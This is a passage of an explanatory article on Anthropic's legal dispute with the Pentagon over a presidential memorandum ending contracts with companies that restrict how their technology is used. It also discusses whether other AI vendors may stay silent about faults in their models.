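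Current incentives might lead a cautious vendor to decide that it is safer not to raise doubts about its technology. The presidential memorandum of June requires the Pentagon to end contracts with companies that limit what it can do with their technology, according to Kane and Chaudhry. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. When Hegseth met Amodei in February, he said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Those vendors' models may be more reliable, or the vendors may not have looked for the same faults, or they may have found them and kept quiet.
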